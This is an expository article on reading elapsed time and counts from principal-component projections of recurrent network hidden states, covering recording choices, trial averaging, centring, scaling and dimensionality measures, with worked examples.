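# Reading Time and Counts from Low-Dimensional Projections of Recurrent Network Activity

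## What it means to read a variable from a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a vector of its own activity from each step to the next. In the simplest networks, this vector, called the hidden state, is the only internal record of earlier inputs. If a task depends on how long ago a signal came, or on how many signals have come, the hidden state usually has to hold information about time or number. Researchers have looked for such information since the late 1980s. They record the hidden state while the network runs, reduce its hundred or so numbers to two or three, plot those over the course of a trial, and name what the plot shows. For example, *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) described a one-dimensional summary of an agent's memory as "a form of clock". The summary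 rose while the agent measured an interval and fell while the agent reproduced it. A name like that can mean several different things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support another.

### The recurrent update

Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained networks of 100 units to respond after learned delays. Their networks have the standard simple form:

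$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \tanh\left(W^{\text{rec}}\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b} + W^{\text{in}}\mathbf{x}_t\right), \qquad \mathbf{z}_t = W^{\text{out}}\mathbf{h}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, with one number per unit. The input is $\mathbf{x}_t$ and the output is $\mathbf{z}_t$. The matrix $W^{\text{rec}}$ sets how strongly each unit affects every unit at the next step, $W^{\text{in}}$ and $W^{\text{out}}$ connect the units to the input and the output, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The function tanh maps each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The weights stay fixed after training, so if the input is the same at steps 10 and 50 of a trial but the output differs, the difference must come from $\mathbf{h}$.

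The equation does not include the step number. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) argued for this arrangement over presenting a whole sequence as one long input vector. A long vector sets a fixed limit on sequence length, and the same pattern looks quite different in it when it starts two positions later. Elman's simple recurrent network copied the hidden units at each step into "context units", which fed back into the hidden units at the next step. Time had no input of its own and was represented only by its effect on the internal state.

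A simple network rewrites its whole hidden state at every step, and anything it stores has to survive the matrix and the tanh each time. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state $\mathbf{c}_t$, and updates it mostly by addition:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{g}_t, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{o}_t \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

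The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The network computes a vector of candidate values $\mathbf{g}_t$, each between −1 and 1, from the current input and the previous hidden state. It uses the same input and hidden state to compute three gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $\mathbf{f}_t$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $\mathbf{i}_t$ sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate $\mathbf{o}_t$ sets how much of the cell state to pass to the hidden state.

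The difference between the cell state and the hidden state matters a lot for timing and counting. Suppose one entry of the cell state grows by 0.1 at every step, reaching 5.0 after 50 steps and 6.0 after 60. These values are easy to tell apart. With the output gate fully open, the matching entry of the hidden state is tanh(5) at step 50 and tanh(6) at step 60, which differ by less than 0.0001. A steady ramp in the cell state can therefore look flat in the hidden state, so researchers studying an LSTM need to state which of the two they recorded.

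The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates but no separate cell state. For each unit, the update gate sets how much of the old value to mix with a new candidate value, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state is used to compute that candidate. Because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, a GRU's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, as in the simple network.

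### Activity space, trajectories and projections

Take a network with three units. Its hidden state is three numbers, so it is a point in a three-dimensional activity space with one axis per unit. While the network runs the point moves, and the path it follows during a trial is its trajectory. Suppose that the network goes through these four states after a start signal:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | (2 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + unit 3) / 3 |
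|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

No single unit separates all four steps. Unit 1 has the same value at steps 1 and 2, unit 2 at steps 0 and 1, and unit 3 at steps 0 and 2. But the weighted sum in the last column rises by exactly 0.3 per step. This is a population code, in which only the joint activity of the units represents the variable. Jarne and colleagues found that their trained networks represented time this way, across the whole population rather than in a dedicated group of units.

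The weights 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 define a direction in activity space. The weighted sum is the projection of the state onto that direction, or how far along it the state lies. Researchers usually subtract the average state first, and the resulting projection is the score. In this example, the subtraction lowers all four values by 0.45 and doesn't change the spacing between them.

The weights in the table were chosen with the answer already known. When the answer is unknown and the network has 128 units, most researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which treats the recorded states as a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, the second is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix of covariances between units. PCA does not use the step numbers. In the three-unit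 example, the first component lies about 12 degrees away from the direction in the table because the states also swing from side to side as they advance. The score on this component still rises at every step, but unevenly. If the swing were twice as large, the first component would point mostly along the swing, and the second would mainly track time.

Principal components are ordered by how much variance they capture, so a variable that matters to the task may rank low. For example, Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences with nested clauses. The second component marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural, but to show how the network represented the nesting, he plotted component 1 against component 11.

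### Four claims

Someone who sees the first component rise steadily through a trial and writes that "the network keeps time" may be making any of four claims:

1. The score on the component correlates with elapsed time.
2. A decoder, meaning a model (usually linear) fitted to predict a variable from the hidden state, can recover elapsed time.
3. The component carries elapsed time, and not some other quantity that varied with it in the recorded trials.
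4. The network's behaviour depends on the component, so that changing the score changes what the network does.

An imaginary network shows how each can hold without the next. It receives a click every ten steps for 100 steps and must then report the pitch of the last click.

Suppose a start signal sets the hidden state moving for 20 steps, after which it settles. Apart from the stored pitch, the state is then the same at step 40 as at step 90, so no decoder can tell the two steps apart. A score that rises evenly while the state is moving and then stays flat still has a correlation of about 0.63 with elapsed time over the whole trial.

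Now suppose the score rises by one at each click, and the clicks come every ten steps. A decoder that multiplies the score by ten gives the elapsed time to within ten steps. If the clicks come every five steps instead, the same decoder returns twice the true time, because the component carries the number of clicks. The decoder's accuracy on the original trials did not show whether the component carried count or time, because the two rose together in all of them.

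Finally, suppose the score rises with the number of time steps, however the clicks are spaced. The component then carries elapsed time. But the task only requires the network to report a pitch. If no weights pass the score on to anything that affects that report, an experimenter can hold the score at any value without changing the network's answers.

The last case is plausible. Elman pointed out that for some of his sentences, the network did not need information from earlier clauses to predict the next word, yet its hidden states differed between the first and second relative clauses. He inferred that the information was unnecessary from what the task required, and did not alter the states to see whether the predictions changed. His result therefore shows that the network carried information it did not need, which is a slightly weaker claim than that it carried information it did not use.

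Inspecting the output weights would not show whether the network uses the variable either. Jarne and colleagues penalised any output before the response was due, which pushes the hidden state during the wait into directions that the output weights do not pick up. Activity in those directions has no immediate effect on the output, but it may still produce the response later, once the recurrent weights have carried it into a direction that the output weights do pick up.

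The strongest of the four claims also does not guarantee the others. If the task had been to report whether more than five clicks had come, changing the score on the counting component would have changed the answer, even though that component does not carry time. Time can also be decoded from the network's state when a given component has no correlation with it. If the state moves once around a circle at constant speed during a trial, its position gives the time within the trial, but its score on the axis through the starting point falls and then rises again, and has zero correlation with time.

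Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A plot is enough to show a correlation, but decoding has to be tested on trials that weren't used for fitting. To show that a component carries time, an experimenter needs conditions in which time doesn't vary together with the other variables that could explain the component's activity. Showing that the network uses the component requires intervening on the network while it runs.

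### Where the practice comes from

The first studies looked at very small trained networks. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on strings from a small artificial grammar and clustered the hidden states by similarity. They found that the states encoded information about the whole path taken through the grammar. Elman thought clustering was useful for showing which states are alike, but that it played down how the network moves between them, so he turned to principal components and plotted trajectories. He also noted a limitation that still applies, which is that PCA is linear, while a network may combine its components nonlinearly.

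Systems neuroscientists arrived at similar plots after first studying single neurons. They had long described each neuron by its tuning, that is, by how its firing follows some external variable. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, explains that this is difficult in motor cortex because individual units respond to such varied mixtures of movement and time that it is hard to define what even one of them computes. Researchers studying populations started with the joint activity and went back to single units afterwards. Much of their work rests on the hypothesis that a few underlying variables govern the activity of many neurons. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) adds a caution, using a network that can be solved exactly. Two variables rotating on a circle determine everything the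 network's units do, but once each unit applies its step-shaped nonlinearity, no finite number of linear dimensions contains the activity, so a few principal components can describe a recording poorly even when the underlying process is simple.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, brought the two lines together by treating a trained network as a dynamical system. Write $F(\mathbf{x})$ for the velocity of the network's state at the point $\mathbf{x}$. Their method searches for states where

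$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(\mathbf{x})|^2$$

is zero (fixed points) or very small (slow points), and then studies the nearly linear dynamics around each. One of their networks had 1,000 units and three outputs, each of which had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, which makes eight possible memories. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Others were saddle points, stable in every direction but one, and these lay between the memories.

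They plotted all this on the first three principal components, but their explanation did not come from those components. The input pulses lay in other dimensions, so the three-component plot leaves out what triggers a change of memory. They tested the role of the saddles separately, by raising the size of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory.

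The approach spread to networks trained on less artificial material. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that networks trained to classify the sentiment of text develop an approximate line attractor, a line of states along which the network barely moves unless input pushes it. It is less clear how far such findings carry over from one network to another. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), an overview that covers this work, networks trained on the same task end up with different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The timing networks of Jarne and colleagues do not fit that description well. After training on the same delayed-response task, some oscillated and others ramped or decayed, with comparable performance. For timing, at least, it seems unsafe to assume that an axis found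 in one network has a counterpart in another.

### Where researchers apply it now

Researchers still mainly study small networks trained on a single laboratory task, because the experimenter controls every input. Reinforcement-learning agents with an LSTM or similar memory are harder to interpret, since an agent's actions change what it sees next. The newest application is to language models with recurrent depth, which run the same block of layers several times before producing each token (a word or piece of a word). The "time" in their hidden states is the number of passes through the block, not the position in the text.

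*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) presents such a model and projects its states onto the first six principal components. The state converges for many tokens, but for others it moves in orbits or drifts steadily in one direction. The paper suggests that the model uses these movements for arithmetic and deliberation, though the plots do not establish that. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded the hidden states of Huginn, a model of this type, on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in them. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) says that an orbit may support the computation, or may be a slowly fading oscillation that continues after everything else has settled. In terms of the four claims, the movement has been observed, but nobody has yet shown in general that behaviour depends on it.

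Some of the regularity may not come from training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four models and found that three settle into a fixed point at each layer. A PCA plot for one of these three shows the state tracing the same loop on every pass. Most of the models they ran with random weights also settled, provided that the architecture fed the original input back in at each pass. A tidy loop on two components is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

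Several recent papers use low-dimensional projections only for display. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) follows a recurrent maze-solving model through 512 updates on one maze and uses PCA only to plot the states on two components, which hold 77.0% of the variance. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that take six reasoning steps in their hidden states before answering. They also plotted low-dimensional projections, but computed their measures of step size, direction and stability on the full 768-dimensional states.

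## Recording hidden units and computing principal components

A plot of a hidden state on two or three principal components depends on how the state was recorded. For example, which cue trials are aligned to and whether they are averaged can determine what the first component appears to track.

### Recording the activity

The experimenter first freezes the weights, because training during the recording would change the network between trials and add variance to the recorded activity. Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, studied how a network's activity changed as its memory tasks got harder. They saved a copy of the network after each level of difficulty, ran each copy on 10 batches of 64 sequences held out from training, and analysed each copy separately.

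The experimenter then runs the network through many trials and stores its state at every step, producing an array indexed by trial, time step and unit. For example, 200 trials of 100 steps in a network of 128 units give 2.56 million numbers. The array has no labels, so the experimenter also has to save the inputs, the actions and the step at which each cue came. The states and labels can easily end up misaligned by one step. A recurrent network computes $\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$ from $\mathbf{x}_t$, so the response to a cue appears one step later if the experimenter stores the state before each update rather than after it.

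With an LSTM, the experimenter must also choose between the cell state and the hidden state. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring such recordings, reports that cell states were easier to work with. But the cell state can be a poor guide to what the network is about to output. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) tested how well a separate decoder could recover a two-layer language model's prediction from each kind of internal vector. Decoding from the last layer's hidden state gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 70, close to the language model's own 66.5, while decoding from that layer's cell state gave one several orders of magnitude higher. The cell state is therefore better suited to studying what the network stores, and the hidden state to studying what affects the current output. Neither is the network's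 whole memory, since the next update uses both.

With a reinforcement-learning agent, the experimenter must also choose whether to sample each action from the probabilities the agent computes or always take the most likely action. Sampling matches how the agent usually behaved in training, but it makes two runs of the same trial diverge. Because actions change what the agent sees next, some of the variance in its hidden state then comes from differences in input. Always taking the most likely action removes this source of variation, but may lead the agent into situations it rarely met in training.

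### Averaging and aligning trials

The next choice is whether to average trials or keep them separate. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) do both in *From Signals to Trajectories*, a primer on electrical (EEG) and magnetic (MEG) recordings of brain activity. In the EEG example, they averaged each person's trials within each condition, which left 81,832 rows (106 people × 4 conditions × 193 time samples) of 64 channels. In the MEG example, they kept all 12,642 trials separate, which gave about 2.5 million rows of 36 sensors.

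Averaging preserves activity that repeats across trials of a condition and shrinks everything else, but it does not remove the time-like artefacts that smooth noise can produce. If a network's internal clock ran fast on some trials and slow on others, the average would hide this. Hadid and colleagues warn against fitting components to data from which averaging has already removed the variability of interest. It is safer to fit the components to single trials and average the scores afterwards. Because projection is linear, averaging the scores on a given set of axes gives the same result as projecting the average state, so the order affects only which axes are found.

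Hadid and colleagues computed speed on each trial before averaging, because averaging the states first can hide movement. If the state moves in one direction on half the trials and in the opposite direction on the other half, the average state does not move.

Averaging over every trial, regardless of condition, is an extreme case. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies PCA to the hidden states of a 64-unit LSTM, averaged across all test simulations. The LSTM follows a simulated material through a sequence of loads. Early steps form a compact cluster and later ones spread out, which the paper links to accumulating plastic deformation. But this averaging leaves only one point per step, so the plot can only show what changes with the step number. It would look much the same whether the network tracked deformation, position in the sequence,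 or the loading segment, since the average activity also shifts at the segment boundaries near steps 25, 50 and 75.

Averaging also requires aligning the trials to an event. In Deverett and colleagues' task, an agent measured an interval and then reproduced it. A Ready cue marked the start of the interval, and a Set cue marked its end 10 to 100 frames later. They plotted the average activity for each interval length twice. When aligned to Ready, the curves for all lengths rise together and turn down one by one as each Set cue arrives. When aligned to Set, the curves fall from different heights, with the longest intervals starting highest. The first plot suggests a clock that starts at Ready and the second suggests a stored duration, though both show the same activity. If they had averaged all the interval lengths together after aligning to Ready, each point beyond frame 10 would have mixed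 trials in which the agent was still measuring with trials in which it had begun to reproduce the interval.

Alignment does not affect components fitted to whole single trials, because reordering the rows of the data does not change the components. Alignment matters when the experimenter averages across trials or selects a window around an event.

Trials of unequal length can be joined end to end, as *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* describes doing with the states from 1,000 test documents. Long trials then contribute more rows and have more influence on the components. Cutting every trial to the length of the shortest avoids this but discards the late steps, which are often the ones that matter for timing. Filling short trials with zeros is worse, because PCA treats the zeros as states the network visited. Stretching all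 trials to a common length replaces elapsed time with the fraction of the trial completed, and a network may represent one without the other.

Finally, the experimenter can fit the components to the whole trial or to only one part, such as the wait between two cues. Components fitted to one part may describe the others badly. Components fitted separately to two conditions have different axes, so their scores are not comparable, and Hadid and colleagues recommend one shared set of axes for any comparison. The experimenter can also project data onto the axes that were not used to fit them. The sentiment study found its networks' fixed points separately and then projected them onto components fitted to the recorded states. Most of the variation among the fixed points lay along those components, which suggests that the states had stayed near the fixed points.

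### From the array to the scores

PCA needs a table with two dimensions, so the experimenter stacks the trials on top of each other. This gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one for each recorded state, and $p$ columns, one for each unit. The next step is to subtract each unit's mean over all rows. Writing $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ for the vector of these means and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of $n$ ones, the centred matrix and the covariance matrix are

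$$X_c = X - \mathbf{1}\bar{\mathbf{h}}^\top, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n-1}X_c^\top X_c$$

The diagonal of $S$ holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of units.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the components from here. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be a direction of length 1. The scores along it are $X_c\mathbf{a}$, and their variance is $\mathbf{a}^\top S\mathbf{a}$. To find the direction with the most variance while keeping its length at 1, they maximise

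$$\mathbf{a}^\top S\mathbf{a} - \lambda(\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{a} - 1)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\mathbf{a}$ to zero gives $S\mathbf{a} = \lambda\mathbf{a}$, so $\mathbf{a}$ is an eigenvector of $S$. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{a}^\top$ shows that the variance along $\mathbf{a}$ is $\lambda$. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Repeating the search among directions at right angles to it gives the eigenvector with the second largest eigenvalue, and so on. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

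If the eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix $A$, the scores are $Z = X_cA$. Splitting $Z$ back into trials and putting the time steps in order gives the trajectories. Terminology varies between papers, and Jolliffe and Cadima call each column of scores a "principal component" and the entries of each eigenvector "loadings".

Most software skips the covariance matrix and uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the centred matrix as $X_c = ULA^\top$. The columns of $U$ and of $A$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and $L$ is diagonal. Then

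$$X_c^\top X_c = AL^2A^\top$$

so $A$ holds the same eigenvectors as before, and each squared singular value divided by $n-1$ is an eigenvalue of $S$. The number of rows limits how many components there are. If an experimenter averages a 128-unit network's activity over all trials and is left with 50 time steps, no more than 49 components can have any variance.

### An example by hand

Suppose a network of two units runs for four steps on each of two trials, A and B, with a different stimulus on each trial. Over the eight recorded states, unit 1 has mean −0.30 and unit 2 has mean 0.40.

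| Trial | Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| A | 2 | −0.44 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 3 | −0.28 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 4 | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | −0.48 | 0.14 | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 2 | −0.32 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
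| B | 3 | −0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 0.2848 for unit 1 and 0.1952 for unit 2, and the products of the two columns add up to 0.1536. With eight rows, the covariance matrix is

$$S = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix}0.2848 & 0.1536\\ 0.1536 & 0.1952\end{pmatrix}$$

Leaving aside the factor of 1/7, the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets solve $\lambda^2 - 0.48\lambda + 0.032 = 0$, where 0.48 is the sum of the diagonal and 0.032 is the determinant. The solutions are 0.40 and 0.08. For the eigenvalue 0.40, the first row gives $(0.2848 - 0.40)a_1 + 0.1536a_2 = 0$, so $a_2 = 0.75a_1$. Scaled to length 1, the first component is (0.8, 0.6). The second component, perpendicular to the first, is (−0.6, 0.8).

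The first score in the table is then 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.6 × (−0.10) = −0.3. The PC1 score rises by 0.2 per step in both trials, while the PC2 score separates A from B and stays constant across steps. The variances are 0.40/7 and 0.08/7, so PC1 accounts for 83% of the total variance. If the experimenter had averaged the two trials first, PC1 would have accounted for 100%, and the analysis would not have shown that the network also distinguished the stimuli.

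### Signs and rotations

If $\mathbf{a}$ solves $S\mathbf{a} = \lambda\mathbf{a}$, then so does $-\mathbf{a}$. The sign of a component is therefore arbitrary, and two software packages may return opposite signs for the same data. In the example, (−0.8, −0.6) is just as correct, and with it the PC1 score falls through the trial. Whether a score ramps up or down means nothing by itself, but a difference in direction between two conditions on the same component is meaningful. Researchers who compare several networks can choose each sign by a rule, such as requiring the score to be higher at the end of the interval than at the start.

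Components with equal variance are even less determined. According to *Seven confluence principles*, a paper on the statistics of atomic charges, any rotation of such components gives new ones that are equally good. This happens when a state moves around a circle at constant speed, because every axis in the plane of the circle captures the same variance. Exact ties are rare in recorded data, but near ties cause almost as much trouble. Suppose two directions have variances of 1.05 and 1.00, and a second batch of trials adds a covariance of 0.05 between them. The components turn by 32 degrees. If the variances had been 4 and 1, the same covariance would have turned them by only 1 degree. When two eigenvalues are close, describing the plane that the two components span is safer than naming each axis.

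### Centring

SVD gives the principal components only if the experimenter subtracts the mean first. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, point out that covariance functions in common software do this automatically but SVD functions do not, and that people often forget the step.

In the worked example, the mean state, (−0.30, 0.40), is far from zero compared with how much the states vary. Without centring, the first component becomes (−0.6, 0.8), which points exactly along the mean. The score on it is 0.6 at every step of trial A and 0.4 at every step of trial B. Someone looking only at this component would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track time.

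How close the first uncentred component comes to the mean depends on the size of the mean relative to the spread. Rearranging a result of Kim and You gives

$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{|\bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two, and $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances along any component, computed by dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$. Kim and You suggest that the first component is more likely to match the mean as the number of samples grows. For recordings of one network, though, more trials leave both the variances and the mean about where they were, so collecting more data should not change the angle much.

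A common shortcut is to skip centring and discard the first component. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the first uncentred component was almost parallel to the mean in practice, in which case the shortcut often does little harm. For timing networks, it can do serious harm. If all units start at zero and ramp in fixed proportion to one another, the mean state lies on the ramp. Kim and You prove that when the mean is parallel to the first centred component, the first uncentred component has the same direction, so discarding it would remove the ramp.

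Leaving out the centring can also be deliberate. In *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing*, Kabayama, Komuro and colleagues (2025) studied networks of 1,000 units with random recurrent weights, in which only the output weights were trained. The equations are symmetric, so the mirror image of any possible path through the origin of activity space is also a possible path. When such a network learns to reproduce a chaotic system, it also acquires a mirrored version that it was not trained to produce. To keep this symmetry, Kabayama and colleagues took the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ without subtracting the mean. Mirrored states then have exactly opposite scores, and the origin of the plot lies halfway between the two versions. If they had centred on a path that stayed within one version, that version would be in the middle of the plot and the other off to one side.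 However, without centring, their first component may largely reflect how far the activity lies from the origin, so its rank is a weaker guide to how much the activity moves in that direction.

Other subtractions remove more than the overall mean. Subtracting the average over trials at each time step removes any change over time that all trials share, which would delete PC1 in the worked example. Subtracting each trial's first state, a form of baseline correction, would delete PC2 instead, because the two trials would become identical.

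### Scaling

Principal components are ordered by variance, which depends on the scale of each unit's activity. If three independent units each have variance 1, each accounts for about 33% of the total. Multiplying one unit's activity by 3 doesn't change the information in the recording, but it raises that unit's variance to 9, which is 9/11 of the new total, or about 82%, and the first component then points along that unit's axis.

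Dividing each unit's centred activity by its standard deviation makes the result independent of such rescaling. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend this when variables have different units of measurement, but consider the plain covariance matrix sensible when they all have the same one. The hidden units of a simple network or GRU share one fixed range, so leaving them unscaled is usually reasonable. The risk in standardising them is that a unit that varies by 0.001 would count as much as one that varies across the whole range.

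Cell states have no fixed range. An entry that climbs evenly from 0 to 6 during a trial has a variance of 3, while an entry that stays between −1 and 1 can't have a variance above 1. Principal components of unscaled cell states therefore give more weight to units that accumulate, and a ramp on the first component may come from a small number of them. Deverett and colleagues found their ramp in the first component of 128 cell-state units. Showing the loadings alongside such a plot would let readers see how many units the ramp depends on.

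The same problem arises when one analysis mixes different kinds of signal. Hadid and colleagues rescaled their MEG data by the noise level before PCA because the two types of sensor measure in different physical units. Voce and colleagues ran PCA separately on the recurrent units and on each layer of the attached feedforward module.

### What to report

The table gives the details that another person would need to repeat an analysis, with entries for an imaginary timing study.

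| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | Final training checkpoint, weights frozen, random seed 3 |
| Trials | 500 new trials, 50 at each of ten interval lengths |
| Actions | Most likely action at every step |
| State | 128 cell-state units, stored after each update, reset to zero before each trial |
| Time window | From the first cue to the response, at full length |
| Averaging | None before fitting; scores averaged by interval length and aligned to the second cue |
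| Centring and scaling | Each unit's mean over all rows subtracted; no scaling or baseline correction |
| Fit | One PCA for all conditions |
| Sign | PC1 score higher at the second cue than at the first |

Hadid and colleagues add that if the scores will later feed a decoder, the components must be computed from the training trials alone, so that the test trials don't influence the axes. It also helps to publish the mean vector and the eigenvectors, so that others can place new recordings from the same network on the original axes. For three components of a 128-unit network, this means publishing 512 numbers.

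## How much variance the components capture

A plot of two or three components leaves out the rest of the activity, so papers usually report the fraction of variance those components capture. This fraction depends on the task and the recording as well as the network, so it can vary widely for a single network.

### Shares, thresholds and the participation ratio

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_p$, and component $k$ has variance share $s_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$. The cumulative share of the first $k$ components is $s_1 + \dots + s_k$. Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10.

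| Component | Eigenvalue | Share | Cumulative share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 0.3600 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5% | 100% | 0.0025 |

Researchers often reduce such a list to one number, an effective dimension, for example by counting the components needed to reach a threshold share of the variance. Here, three components reach 90% and four reach 95%. Voce and colleagues used the 95% count for their memory networks.

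The other common summary is the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

In the example, the participation ratio is 100/41.5, or about 2.4. The ratio is 1 if one component holds all the variance, and $M$ if $M$ components share it equally. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* uses the ratio for a recurrent network of 256 units because it doesn't need an arbitrary threshold. A threshold count can also jump when the shares change only slightly. If the fifth share in the table rose from 5.0% to 5.1%, the 95% count would go from four to five, while the participation ratio would hardly change.

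The two summaries can also put networks in opposite orders:

| Variance shares | Components for 90% | Components for 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 80%, then 100 of 0.2% each | 51 | 76 | 1.6 |
| Ten of 10% each | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The first network has far fewer dimensions than the second by the participation ratio, but far more by the 95% count. The ratio squares each component's share of the variance, so small components barely affect it, however many there are. It can't exceed $1/s_1^2$, where $s_1$ is the first component's share, so it stays below 2.8 when that share is 60%. The count includes small components until the total share reaches 95%. The ratio is therefore better for judging how concentrated the variance is, and the count is better for judging how many axes are needed to reconstruct the activity.

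Neither number counts the variables that the network represents. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate the intrinsic dimension (the number of continuous variables needed to specify a state) from the embedding dimension (the number of linear dimensions the states occupy). A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat and three or more if it is warped.

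A time code can spread its variance over many components even though elapsed time is a single variable. Suppose 50 units become active one after another, each for a single step. The state gives the elapsed time exactly, but 49 components share the variance equally, so the participation ratio is 49. If the same 50 units ramped together in fixed proportion, the state would also give the elapsed time exactly, but the participation ratio would be 1.

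### Changes that come from the recording

Noise adds variance in every direction. In a network of 128 units with the five eigenvalues above and no other variance, independent noise with a variance of 0.05 in each unit adds 0.05 to every eigenvalue, or 6.4 in total. The first component's share falls from 60% to 37%, the participation ratio rises from 2.4 to 6.3, and the 95% count rises from 4 to 112. Averaging 50 repeats of each trial cuts the noise variance to 0.001 per unit, which changes the three numbers to 59%, 2.5 and 5. The same network could therefore appear to have 5 dimensions in a paper that reports averaged trials and 112 in one that reports single trials.

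Artificial networks often have no internal noise, but random inputs or sampled actions can have much the same effect. Averaging then also removes real differences between trials, as in the earlier two-unit example.

Too few samples make activity look more concentrated than it is. If $N$ units carry independent noise of equal variance, the true participation ratio is $N$, but an estimate from $n$ independent samples is about $Nn/(N+n)$. For 128 units and 50 samples, the estimate is about 36. Successive states of a recurrent network resemble each other, so 50 steps of one trial provide less information than 50 independent samples.

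The number of rows limits the number of components, and this limit is tightest when the experimenter keeps only one average state per condition. Two conditions give two points, and a single component always captures 100% of the variance between them.

A component's variance also depends on how long its changes last. If a component switches between two values a distance $d$ apart and spends a fraction $q$ of the recording at the second value, its variance is $q(1-q)d^2$. For a component that switches halfway through each trial, this is $0.25d^2$. For one that switches only during a two-step response in a 100-step trial, it is about $0.02d^2$, although the state moves just as far. Keeping only the steps around the response would give the response component the larger variance.

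A recording may also include periods with different patterns of activity. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* examined 26 recordings from mouse visual cortex, with 125 to 520 neurons each, and found stretches of roughly steady activity separated by abrupt changes. It recommends measuring dimension both within and across these states instead of reporting a single number. The same applies to timing trials, where activity may vary along different directions during waiting and responding.

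### How a simple task limits the dimension

Neuroscientists regularly find that a few components describe the activity of a hundred or more neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, argued that this simplicity may often come from the task. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, turned the argument into a theorem about trial-averaged activity.

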